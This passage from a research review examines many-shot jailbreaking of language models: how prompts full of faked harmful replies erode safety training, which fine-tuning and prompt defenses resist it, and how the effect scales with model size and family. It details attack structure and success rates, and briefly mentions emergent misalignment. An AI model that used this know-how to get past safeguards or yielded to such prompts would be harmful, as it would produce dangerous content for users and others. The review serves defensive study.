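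### Training against many-shot prompts

Ordinary post-training data may contain no prompts full of bad examples, so Anil and colleagues next trained on such prompts directly. Each training prompt held 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which makes eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. They included all eight combinations to teach the model to answer well whatever came before. They trained on about a billion tokens and tested the model on prompts with up to 30 examples.

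The result matched the earlier one. The intercept rose, and examples of harmful answers still made another harmful answer more likely, at about the same rate as before fine-tuning. Examples of harmless answers no longer affected the probability of a harmless answer, because the fine-tuned model was already likely to give one without them.

Targeted reinforcement learning also raised the intercept without changing the slope. The researchers started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They replaced the harmlessness prompts in the usual mix with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples, and used a preference model to penalize harmful answers. This result held even when many-shot prompts made up half of the mix.

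Part of that rise in the NLL of the prewritten harmful answers may have little to do with harm. The prewritten harmless answers also became less likely during this training, which Anil and colleagues attribute to the model's wording drifting away from that of their test answers. The same drift would raise the NLL of the harmful answers.

Anil and colleagues write in their summary for Anthropic's website that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak". But their paper leaves open that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could work, provided it flattens the slope or raises the floor.

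### Training that flattened the curve

A year later, Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, reported such a result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had already fine-tuned its models on safe replies that follow unsafe examples, and this "effectively" neutralized even prompts with 256 examples, with little or no increase in needless refusals.

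The 8B model was less robust. With 48 examples, it gave inappropriate replies to nearly all of the insult questions and almost half of one set of harmful questions. Meta's published measurements come from the 405B model, and its test ended with a question unrelated to the examples, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery drew the examples and the final question from the same set. Both results can therefore be right, but Meta's claim clearly does not hold for every model in the family and every behavior.

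Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all of the model's layers on about 4,000 items. Some were many-shot prompts that contained 8 to 65 examples of insults or 8 to 49 examples of answers to harmful questions, and each ended in a proper reply. They trained the model to predict only that final reply, not the bad examples before it. The other items were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's general abilities and its in-context learning.

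Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether the replies to 100 questions from each test set were appropriate. Where the judges disagreed, the table gives both figures.

| Test set | Examples in prompt | Appropriate before | Appropriate after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 48 | 3–4% | 97–100% | +0.001 |
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 48 | 54–56% | 98% | −0.011 |
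| Harmful questions, set 2 | 48 | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 28 | 78–79% | 96% | +0.002 |

The first two sets came from the same sources as the training prompts but used different questions. The other two came from other sources, so the protection carried over to unfamiliar requests. On set 2 the slope turned positive, meaning that each further bad example made a bad reply slightly less likely. The trained model may have learned to refuse after a run of bad examples.

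Each slope is the change in the logarithm of the average NLL per token when the number of examples doubles. Before the fine-tuning, the slope on insults was −0.013, which means the NLL fell by at most 3% per doubling. Yet the share of inappropriate replies rose from about 2% with no examples to more than 95% with 48. So when answers are long, behavior can change almost completely even though the slope is nearly flat. The judged replies are therefore much better evidence than the slopes that the fine-tuning worked.

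Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defense outside the model. Special markers tell a chat model which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from whatever a user types, so that faked replies look less like the model's own. Without fine-tuning, stripping the markers raised appropriate replies to 99–100% on all three sets of harmful questions, but on insults only to 27% according to one judge and 46% according to the other. The researchers suspect that this small model could not interpret unfamiliar markers, and that a stronger model might interpret them and lose the protection.

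In a side experiment, the researchers trained the model both to predict the faked bad replies in the prompt and to give a proper reply at the end. This flattened the curves remarkably well, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behavior itself. The result fits the exception to Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which covers an assistant that expects faked replies in its prompt.

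### Effects on other abilities

Anil and colleagues feared that any training strong enough to flatten the curve would also damage ordinary in-context learning, since suppressed behaviors seem to return through the same mechanism. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this with a task that a model can solve only by learning from examples, labeling each digit in a string of ones and zeros as odd or even. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one artificial task, and the training data included number puzzles that also depended on learning from examples.

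The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, and it refused harmful ones at least as often as before. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, it scored an average of 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 for the original model. The difference is well within the margin of error.

When the judges compared replies side by side after a long run of friendly exchanges, they preferred the original model to the fine-tuned one, by 52% to 23% for one judge and 59% to 20% for the other. They preferred it by similar margins in conversations collected from real users. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges saw each reply on its own, the two models did not differ significantly in how often they answered appropriately. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations to fix the change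 in style, but they did not test this.

Other fine-tuning methods have had worse side effects. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that train a model on multi-turn conversations in which a user tries to elicit harm. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, these cut the success rate of many-shot prompts from 63.5% to 28% and 25%. The second method, MUSE, also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another. Chen and colleagues do not report how the success rate against the fine-tuned models changes with the number of examples, so it is unclear whether the two methods raise the curve or flatten it.

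### Why the two results differ

The experiments by Anil and colleagues and by Ackerman and Panickssery differ in several ways at once:

| | Claude experiments | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 generation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Examples in training prompts | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Most examples in tests | 30 | 48 |
| Amount of training | about 1 billion tokens (supervised) | about 4,000 items, at most 33 million tokens |
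| What varied in the prompts | harmful or harmless questions and answers | length and the style of the role markers |
| Slope after training | unchanged | flattened or removed |

The amount of training cannot be the reason, since the experiment that failed used at least thirty times as much text.

The length of the training prompts is a more plausible reason. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in their training data, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested no prompts longer than those they had trained on. A model that had learned to resist only short runs of bad examples could do well on the second test and badly on the first. But if that were the whole explanation, the Claude curves should have been flat up to 10 examples and then started to fall, and Anil and colleagues describe no such bend.

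Ackerman and Panickssery point to the role markers. Half of their many-shot training prompts replaced the standard markers with unusual ones, and they say that without this variety the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. They give no figures for that comparison. In the Claude experiments, fine-tuning also failed on test prompts that resembled the training prompts in everything but length, so a lack of variety does not fully explain the failure.

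The models may matter as well. A small model that learns less from its prompt should be easier to protect, and Ackerman and Panickssery call Llama 3.1 8B weak at such learning. Meta's earlier training against many-shot prompts could also have provided part of the protection, leaving the model less to learn from the 4,000 items. Training one model in both ways would be the obvious way to separate these possibilities, but nobody appears to have done it.

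### Prompts longer than those in training

On set 1, where fine-tuning reduced the slope without removing it, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples would still make the model fail. They judged that failures begin when the average NLL of the harmful reply falls to about 1.0 per token. By extending the fitted line, they estimated that this would take roughly 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's 8,192-token context window.

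The window is in fact much larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives up to 128,000 tokens for the Llama 3.1 family, and the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists the same figure for the 8B version. A 32,000-token prompt would fill only a quarter of that, so the projected failure lies well inside the window, in a range the study did not test.

The projection is also very uncertain. The fitted slope on set 1 is −0.011 ± 0.002, and the intercept is 0.10. Within that margin, the line could reach the failure point anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples. At 125 tokens per example, 200 examples would fit easily in the actual context window, but 2,200 would need a window twice as large.

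Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might change beyond the lengths they tested, but consider this unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no such change in larger models, even with hundreds of examples. But those models had not learned to resist runs of up to 65 bad examples, so their results don't establish how far that kind of resistance extends. Length itself may also weaken safety. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that Llama models became less safe in tests with up to 512 examples, even when the examples were harmless. Training on longer prompts might solve both problems, but the flat curves up to 48 examples do not show that the behavior is gone.

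### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights alone and add text to every prompt. Anil and colleagues tried this in two ways on Claude 2.0. One defense added 20 examples of the model refusing harmful questions before the user's text. The other added a warning before the user's text that the coming question might be a trick, and a short reminder after it. Without a defense, attack prompts with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. The refusal examples reduced this to 54%, and the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%.

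The paper's main text describes these results as covering deception requests, while an appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right. In the rates tabulated earlier, deception alone reached 73% at 205 examples, while the average over the four categories was 59%.

The effect of the refusals is about as small as we would expect if each one canceled one harmful example. The model would then behave as if it had read 185 harmful examples instead of 205. Interpolating between the rows of the earlier table, we would expect this to lower the average rate by about three points. The measured drop was seven points, which is not far from this given the number of questions. If so, a developer would have to add refusals in proportion to the number of harmful examples, which Anil and colleagues consider impractical.

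The warning kept the success rate low at every length tested, from 8 to 205 examples, so it clearly did not act like a single added counterexample. This result probably would not hold for other models, since *PANDAS* (2025) found that a similar reminder became less effective on Llama 3.1 8B as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning would interfere with ordinary requests, leaving that to future work.

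The position of the added text seems to matter more than its amount. Chen and colleagues added a single refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At the start of the prompt, it lowered the success rate only from 63.5% to 58%. In the middle it lowered the rate to 42.5%, and at the end, after the user's question, to 4.2%. (The paper gives the 63.5% as the rate both for 32 examples and for 64, so the exact length is uncertain.)

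This is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account, in which independent examples count the same in any order, and equally for the explanation that Chen and colleagues propose. They argue that examples act on the model like small steps of fine-tuning, and that one refusal produces a step large enough to offset the steps from many harmful examples. But they add the effects of refusals and harmful examples together, so order makes no difference in their explanation either.

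A refusal at the end of the prompt might work because the model continues from it rather than directly from the user's question, which makes another refusal more likely. If this were the only reason, the model should also refuse harmless questions, but its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, and refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking requests barely rose. Another possibility is that recent text influences the model more than text from far back in the prompt.

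### Defenses in deployed models

Anthropic had already put some defenses in place when it published its work on many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024. In the summary on Anthropic's website, Anil and colleagues report more success with classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model than with fine-tuning. They say that shortening the context window would be the simplest way to prevent the effect entirely, but it would also remove the benefits of long inputs.

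More recent commercial models resist long prompts better, though not completely. Chen and colleagues found that, with no added defense, prompts containing 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3. Shorter prompts succeeded less often on both models. Tests of this kind cannot show how much of the resistance comes from the model's own training and how much from filters around it.

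Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning can defend a model without training it against the attack, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025). They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini math problems along with many examples of wrong answers, and instructed the models to ignore the examples. The models copied the wrong answers less often when they reasoned longer, although in some settings a small increase in reasoning at first made them copy more often.

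Wrong sums are not a behavior that safety training suppresses, and the results on realistic misuse requests were mixed. Attackers could sometimes phrase these requests so that answering did not clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning did not help against this. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them more vulnerable if an attacker can access the reasoning.

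## What the examples are evidence of

On the Bayesian account, each callous answer is evidence for a callous character, but it also fits other hypotheses. A model might instead infer a narrow task, such as giving the trait-matching answer to this type of question, or a general willingness to do whatever the user asks. These hypotheses all predict the same answer to another question of the same type, so researchers tell them apart by ending the prompt with a different kind of question or changing the mix of examples.

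A task and a character are very similar mathematically. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* treats a persona as one kind of hidden task, and the statements the persona would make as samples from that task. The relevant difference is that identifying a character lets a model predict answers to many more questions than identifying a narrow task does.

### Varied and single-topic examples

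Anil and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over between their four categories of policy-breaking requests in Claude 2.0. Examples from a single category had no effect when the final question came from a different one. Examples drawn from all three of the other categories worked about as well as examples from the final question's own category.

That second result holds for one category of final question. When the researchers repeated the test with varied examples on all four categories, those examples were less effective than matching ones in most cases, but the rate of harmful answers still rose steadily as the number of examples grew.

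A Bayesian learner would behave in much this way. Call the categories A, B, C and D, and suppose the final question comes from D. An exception for a single category has a prior of 1 in 10,000, and a character who complies in every category has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000. Separate exceptions for A, B and C together have a prior of 1 in 10¹², if they are independent. A harmful answer has probability 0.8 where a hypothesis allows it and 0.01 elsewhere. With each example at full weight, the posteriors are as follows:

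| Hypothesis | Prior | After 12 examples from A | After 4 each from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | nearly 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Complies only in A | 0.0001 | 0.99 | about 0 |
| Complies in A, B and C but not D | 10⁻¹² | about 0 | about 0 |
| Complies everywhere | 0.000001 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |
| *Probability of a harmful answer in D* | *0.01* | *0.02* | *0.80* |

Examples from A alone can't distinguish the narrow exception from the broad character, because both predict them equally well. The narrow exception therefore remains a hundred times more probable, however many of these examples the prompt contains. Examples from B and C are very improbable under the narrow exception, so adding them rules it out.

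*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses similar reasoning to explain how children and adults generalize a new word from a few examples. In models of word learning, the learner often assumes that the examples are random draws from everything the word covers. Three Dalmatians then suggest that the word means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", since three random dogs would probably include another breed.

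If language models made that assumption about prompts, the absence of category D would be evidence against the broad character in the table. With four equally common categories, each example from A, B or C would be 4/3 times as probable if D were excluded. At full weight, 48 such examples would overcome the broad character's million-to-one lead. Carry-over to D should then fade as examples accumulate, but Anil and colleagues saw it grow. That growth makes sense if the user chooses the questions, because then only the answers are evidence about the assistant.

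A simpler explanation is that a varied set is more likely to contain something close to the final question. A model that copied from the most similar examples would then show the same pattern without weighing any hypotheses. The advantage of variety also may not be general. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found no consistent benefit from varied topics in open models from 2024, and suggests that differences in where the examples came from may explain the disagreement.

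### Harmless and harmful compliance

Examples of an assistant answering harmful requests also show an assistant doing what the user asks. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful requests and ordinary ones in the same prompt, all with helpful answers. They compared three hypotheses:

- **Total count.** Every compliant answer counts the same, whatever the request.
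- **Harmful count.** Only answers to harmful requests matter, because the model already complies with ordinary ones.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter but not equally, and harmless examples may either raise or lower harmful compliance.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B on 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, with two random selections of examples for each request. A separate model classified the replies, and every reply that was not a refusal counted as compliance.

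Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, Olmo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. This rules out the total-count hypothesis for those three models. Dai and Patel also reject it for GPT-OSS, but the evidence is weak because that model's compliance rate barely changed, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when the harmless examples were rewritten versions of the harmful requests.

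Next, they fixed the number of harmful examples, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones, N_b. They fitted the log-odds of compliance with

$$\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

If only harmful examples matter, β₂ should be zero. The last column below shows how 31 harmless examples would change the odds of harmful compliance, calculated from the fitted β₂.

| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
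|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

In Llama and Gemma, harmless examples roughly halve the odds of compliance. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples, so the harmless examples more than offset the harmful ones.

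Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. In Bayesian terms, those answers would have to be more probable from the assistant than from a character who helps with crimes. Dilution could also happen without a character. In the simplified network that Anil and colleagues used to explain the power law, an attention head averages over all the examples, so harmless ones would reduce the share of harmful content in the average. Comparing prompts with the same proportions but different totals would help distinguish these explanations, since adding examples should keep shifting the model if they accumulate as evidence, but the effect should level off if the model averages them.

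The results also do not show whether the two kinds of example affect one belief or two. A single trait of compliance, strengthened by every compliant answer, would make β₂ positive, so it cannot explain the results for Llama or Gemma. A single scale could still explain them if it ran from the ordinary assistant to a harmful character, with harmless examples moving the model toward the assistant and harmful examples moving it toward the harmful character. To test for separate beliefs, researchers would need to measure a second behavior, such as insulting the user, after the same prompts.

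### Post-training can change what an example means

Dai and Patel repeated the second test on earlier checkpoints of Olmo. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimization, β₂ was −0.011, and it stayed there after the final reinforcement learning stage. When trained only to imitate good answers, the model seems to have generalized from ordinary helpfulness to helping with harmful requests, and preference training removed that link.

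A lower prior alone could not produce this change. In the fitted formula, a lower prior would reduce β₀, the log-odds with no examples, and leave β₂ unchanged. Here the effect of the harmless examples changed, which corresponds to a change in the likelihoods. However, the evidence comes from one model family, and Dai and Patel leave open whether anything inside the network separated general helpfulness from harmful compliance.

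The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 examples of each kind, compliance differed by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and 13 in Olmo, depending on whether the harmful examples were near the final question or far from it. Later examples seem to have more influence, which would also explain why the single refusal that Chen and colleagues added worked best at the end of the prompt. The harmless examples always came first in the main tests, so those tests may understate how strongly harmless examples dilute harmful ones.

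Models can also copy the form of the examples without the behavior. When all the answers in the prompt began with the same neutral word, Llama copied that word in 87% of its refusals and Gemma in almost none. A change caused by examples is therefore not always a step toward the suppressed behavior.

### Carry-over to unrelated questions

A change of character should also affect questions that have nothing to do with the examples. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow bad behavior spreads to unrelated topics. They first saw it in fine-tuning, for instance when models trained to write insecure code began saying they wanted to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would give the trained answer. Somebody who deliberately sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for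 insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested something similar without any training. They put eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice in a prompt, either as an assistant's replies or as documents to consult, and then asked 64 questions on other matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as replies than when it appeared as documents, which had almost no effect. The gap remained on the 35 questions furthest from finance, physical risk and similar subjects. On those, the rate of misaligned answers for financial advice was 29% with replies and 1% with documents, and for sports advice it was 31% and 1%.

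The advice had the same wording in both conditions, so harmful text alone was not enough to change Gemini's behavior. This fits the Bayesian account well, because a document by someone else is poor evidence about the assistant. It also fits a simpler explanation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge, that the model is following an implied instruction to continue the pattern.

The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking shows the opposite trend, so a few examples that change a model's apparent character may work differently from hundreds that restore one behavior.

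How a prompt describes its contents can matter more than the contents themselves. In another test on Gemini, Liu and colleagues used prompts that produced misaligned answers 40–56% of the time. When they added a system message (an instruction that ranks above the user's text) marking the advice as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition was misaligned. G. saw a related effect in Llama 3.1 70B, where the initial surprise at text written in character disappeared when the prompt had already specified the character.

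### Length or number

Adding examples makes a prompt longer, and length alone might weaken safety behavior. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* found that failure rates followed the total length of the context more closely than the number of examples in it. If length were the only cause, the rising curves would not be evidence of what models infer from the examples.

Separating the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of prompt length requires an experiment that varies them independently. Some prompts should have the same length but different numbers of bad examples, with harmless examples of the same form filling the remaining space. Others should have the same number of bad examples but different total lengths. The bad examples should also stay at the same distance from the final question, since recent text has more influence.

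Dai and Patel's design comes close to this. They capped the length of every example, and one set of harmless examples kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. With the total number of examples fixed, compliance still rose with the share of harmful ones in three of the four models. Adding harmless examples made the prompts longer but lowered compliance in two models and hardly changed it in the others, so length cannot be the main cause in their experiment.

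This contradicts the earlier study most directly on the Llama 3.1 family, which both tested. The studies used different test questions and differed in the rest of the prompt, and either difference could explain the contradiction. Dai and Patel also capped the examples at 256,000 characters, very roughly 64,000 tokens, so length might still matter beyond that.

Longer prompts don't always make models more compliant, either. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested AI agents on long inputs and found that their refusal rates shifted unpredictably as researchers added padding, with some models refusing much more often. The agents also became much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens, so a failure in a very long prompt may reflect a general breakdown rather than a return of suppressed behavior.

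The yes/no personality questions are the best evidence that prompt length isn't the only explanation. In Bigelow and colleagues' data sets, the answer that matches the trait is "yes" for half the questions. A model confused by a long prompt should therefore match the trait about half the time, whether it answered at random or favored one word. Instead, models were matching the trait nearly every time within 128 examples. These prompts are also short by current standards, at around 4,000 tokens if each question takes 30.

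### Drift in long coding sessions

An ordinary conversation can become very long without anyone filling it with examples of bad behavior. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied whether the assistant persona changes in such conversations. Their main test used a real session in which the user took 1,242 turns and the programming agent, Claude Code, took 9,643 steps. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions, and discarded it, so the questions could not influence the later conversation.

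The researchers gave 23 models from ten organizations the same text, copied from a real session. Each model also answered after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Another model scored, from 0 to 3, how closely the replies kept to an assistant's usual manner. The main results come from five questions about the model as a programmer. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session text than after the filler.

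The drift was mostly in tone and stated preferences. After the filler, a model asked about its favorite programming language might say it has no preferences, while after the coding session it might choose Python. Choosing Python could count as a mild suppressed behavior under the definition used here if developers had trained the model to disclaim preferences, but it is much less serious than insulting users or helping with crimes. In a follow-up on 57 sessions, answers to questions about the model's identity hardly changed.

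Unlike the behavior in many-shot prompts, the drift did not accumulate. In the follow-up, it was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and declined slightly afterward. Most tests used a window of about 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a gradual change, but full-length sessions gave the same pattern. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions caused similar shifts. The models therefore seem to respond to the general character of a working conversation, and more of the same conversation adds little.

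The size of the drift is also uncertain. On Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and five families of judge models gave conflicting results even on its direction. Their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. Their results were consistent on which models drifted more, and later tests in September 2026 found large differences between newer models. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

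The main test is also hard to interpret because every model read a transcript written by Claude. A model from another company may have simply imitated Claude's style without its own persona weakening. Ding and colleagues also found that a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. However, the reminder told the model that it has no aesthetic preferences, so the models may have resumed their disclaimers only because they were following a new instruction.

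Researchers could still use the copied sessions to test for suppressed behavior by asking the yes/no personality questions at each of the 12 points and reading the log-odds, which requires no judge. If ordinary work slowly moved a model away from the assistant persona, the log-odds of the callous answers should rise over the session.

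## How the number varies with model size and family

The number of examples needed to bring back a suppressed behavior depends on both the model and the behavior. Larger models might need fewer examples because they learn more from the ones in a prompt. But they might need more if safety training leaves them less likely than smaller models to show the behavior before seeing any examples. Few published comparisons separate these two effects.

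### Five sizes of one model

The most direct evidence comes from Anil and colleagues, who tested five models from the Claude 2.0 family, with sizes given only as labels from "tiny" to "huge". All five had been trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. They fitted a power law to each model's curve and found that larger models had larger exponents, so each doubling of the number of examples lowered their NLL by a larger factor. Larger models also tended to need fewer examples to reach a given rate of harmful answers.

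Anil and colleagues write that larger models learn faster on "many tasks", which leaves room for exceptions. They publish neither the parameter counts nor the fitted exponents, so we cannot calculate how many fewer examples a model ten times larger would need. They also do not say whether all five models received the same amount of reinforcement learning.

The trend with model size is plausible because it also appears on harmless tasks. Brown and colleagues had already found that extra examples helped larger versions of GPT-3 more. In Arora and colleagues' synthetic experiments, networks with one or two layers did not learn from examples, and longer, more informative examples sped up learning most in the larger networks.

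### A joint law for size and number of examples

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose a single formula for both variables. They fitted it to an older line of Anthropic models, with four sizes up to 52 billion parameters. It extends the version of the power law that stays finite at zero examples. With *S* for the number of parameters, it reads

$$\text{NLL}(n,S) = C_n\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_S\left(1+\frac{S}{S_c}\right)^{-\alpha_S}$$

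The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, and the second shrinks as the model grows. The paper gives no fitted values for the formula's six constants.

Under this law the exponent α_n is the same for every model size. An extra example lowers the NLL by the same amount in a small model as in a large one, and size determines only the floor that the curve approaches. This seems to contradict the result for the five Claude 2.0 models, whose exponents grew with size.

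Part of the contradiction could come from how a floor looks on logarithmic axes. Suppose the law held for a yes/no question, with C_n = 3, n_c = 4 and α_n = 0.5, and three models differed only in their floors:

| Model | Floor | Probability approached | Apparent slope from 16 to 128 examples | Examples needed for one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 98 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 415 |
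| Small | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.26 | about 4,100 |

The exponent is 0.5 in every row, but a higher floor makes the line look flatter. A researcher who fitted straight lines to these curves would conclude that larger models learn faster. Anil and colleagues do not say whether the fits they used to compare model sizes included a floor.

The floor is probably not the whole explanation, though. The joint law fitted answers to TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and to GSM8K, which contains school math problems. It did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, even though the formula without the size term had fitted each model's psychopathy curve well. Size must therefore have changed more than the floor for psychopathy, the one suppressed behavior in this comparison. This agrees with the Claude 2.0 result.

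The size term is also barely tested. The researchers fitted its three constants to only four model sizes, so it could have matched almost any smooth decline. Extending the law to models much larger than 52 billion parameters would be a guess.

### Faster learning against a lower start

The two effects of size can make a large model look safer in short prompts and less safe in long ones. In the invented example below, safety training has made the behavior much rarer in the large model, but that model also learns faster. Both curves follow the simple power law with no floor.

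| Model | C | α | Probability after 1 example | After 10 | After 64 | Examples needed for one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0.4 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 140 |
| Large | 10 | 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 45 |

After one example, the behavior is about 150 times rarer in the large model than in the small one. The two models are equally likely to show it at ten examples, and beyond that the large model is more likely to. A tester who stopped at five examples would wrongly conclude that the large model is less likely to show the behavior in long prompts. To withstand 140 examples, as the small model does, the large model would need C = 22, or a probability of about 3 in 10 billion of showing the behavior after one example.

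The linear Bayesian formula, which divides the starting deficit in log-odds by the evidence weight of each example, leads to a similar conclusion. If each example shifts a large model's log-odds twice as far as a small model's, the large model needs twice the starting deficit to withstand the same number of examples. If the small model's prior odds were 1 to 10,000, the large model's would have to be 1 to 100 million.

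Some evidence suggests that larger models start with lower odds of failure. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested twelve models and found that larger ones within the Llama and Qwen families failed less often. Added pressure shifted the log-odds of failure by a broadly similar amount at every size. These tests did not vary the number of examples, but if examples worked like that added pressure, larger models would need more of them, because they would start lower and each example would shift their log-odds by about the same amount.

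Orgad and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, and the results hint at this outcome. At 256 examples, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower harmfulness score than the 14-billion-parameter one. Both scores were still rising, so a longer prompt might have reversed the order. The difference is still a reason not to treat the Claude 2.0 result as a general rule.

A count of harmful answers can make a very small model look more robust than it is, because the model may be unable to produce a harmful answer. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, saw the rate of unsafe answers from Gemma 2B drop at 32 examples. When they read the answers, they found nonsense that their classifier had counted as safe. Yes/no questions reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a model that can't follow the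 prompt may answer them at random.

### Comparisons across families

Anil and colleagues put the psychopathy questions to five models from four developers. Around 128 examples were enough to bring back the suppressed behavior in all five, even though the developers trained their models separately and Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B.

However, 128 is only the number of examples by which all five models had switched, and each could have switched much earlier. A model that reached even odds at 10 examples and another that reached them at 70 could both answer psychopathically nearly every time by 128. Comparing the number of examples each model needs to reach even odds would be more sensitive, but the paper does not tabulate those numbers. Llama 2 also could not be tested far beyond 128 examples, because its 4,096-token window holds only about 136 questions of 30 tokens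 each. Google's models are missing because they did not provide the token probabilities that the measurement requires.

Arora and colleagues measured curves for seven instruct models from the Gemma and Llama families. They publish these curves as plots and tabulate only how well each formula fits. The table gives the errors of their Bayesian law, with the three personality sets averaged:

| Model | Tokens used | Error, personality questions | Error, harmful requests |
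|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4,000 | 0.091 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 4,000 | 0.104 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 7B | 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,000 | 0.049 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,000 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,000 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.35 |

These errors show where an estimate of the number of examples needed would be meaningful, but not which model needs more. On personality questions, the law fits the Llama models from 3 billion parameters upward closely, while its errors on the Gemma models are several times larger. The other formulas did only slightly better on Gemma, so the poor fit comes from the curves rather than from the Bayesian law. On harmful requests, the errors are large in every model and show no clear trend with model size. Arora and colleagues give fitted parameters only for Llama 3.1 8B, so their results cannot show how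 the prior or the evidence weight changes across the seven models.

Pernisi and colleagues tested six models from four families: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of Gemma and two of Qwen 1.5. All date from 2024 and have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers took 418 harmful questions from two English data sets, generated unsafe answers with a model that had no safety training, and translated the pairs into Italian. GPT-4 then classified the tested models' replies. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 68% with one example to 84% with 32. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of unsafe answers fell in all six models, with diminishing returns and wide confidence intervals.

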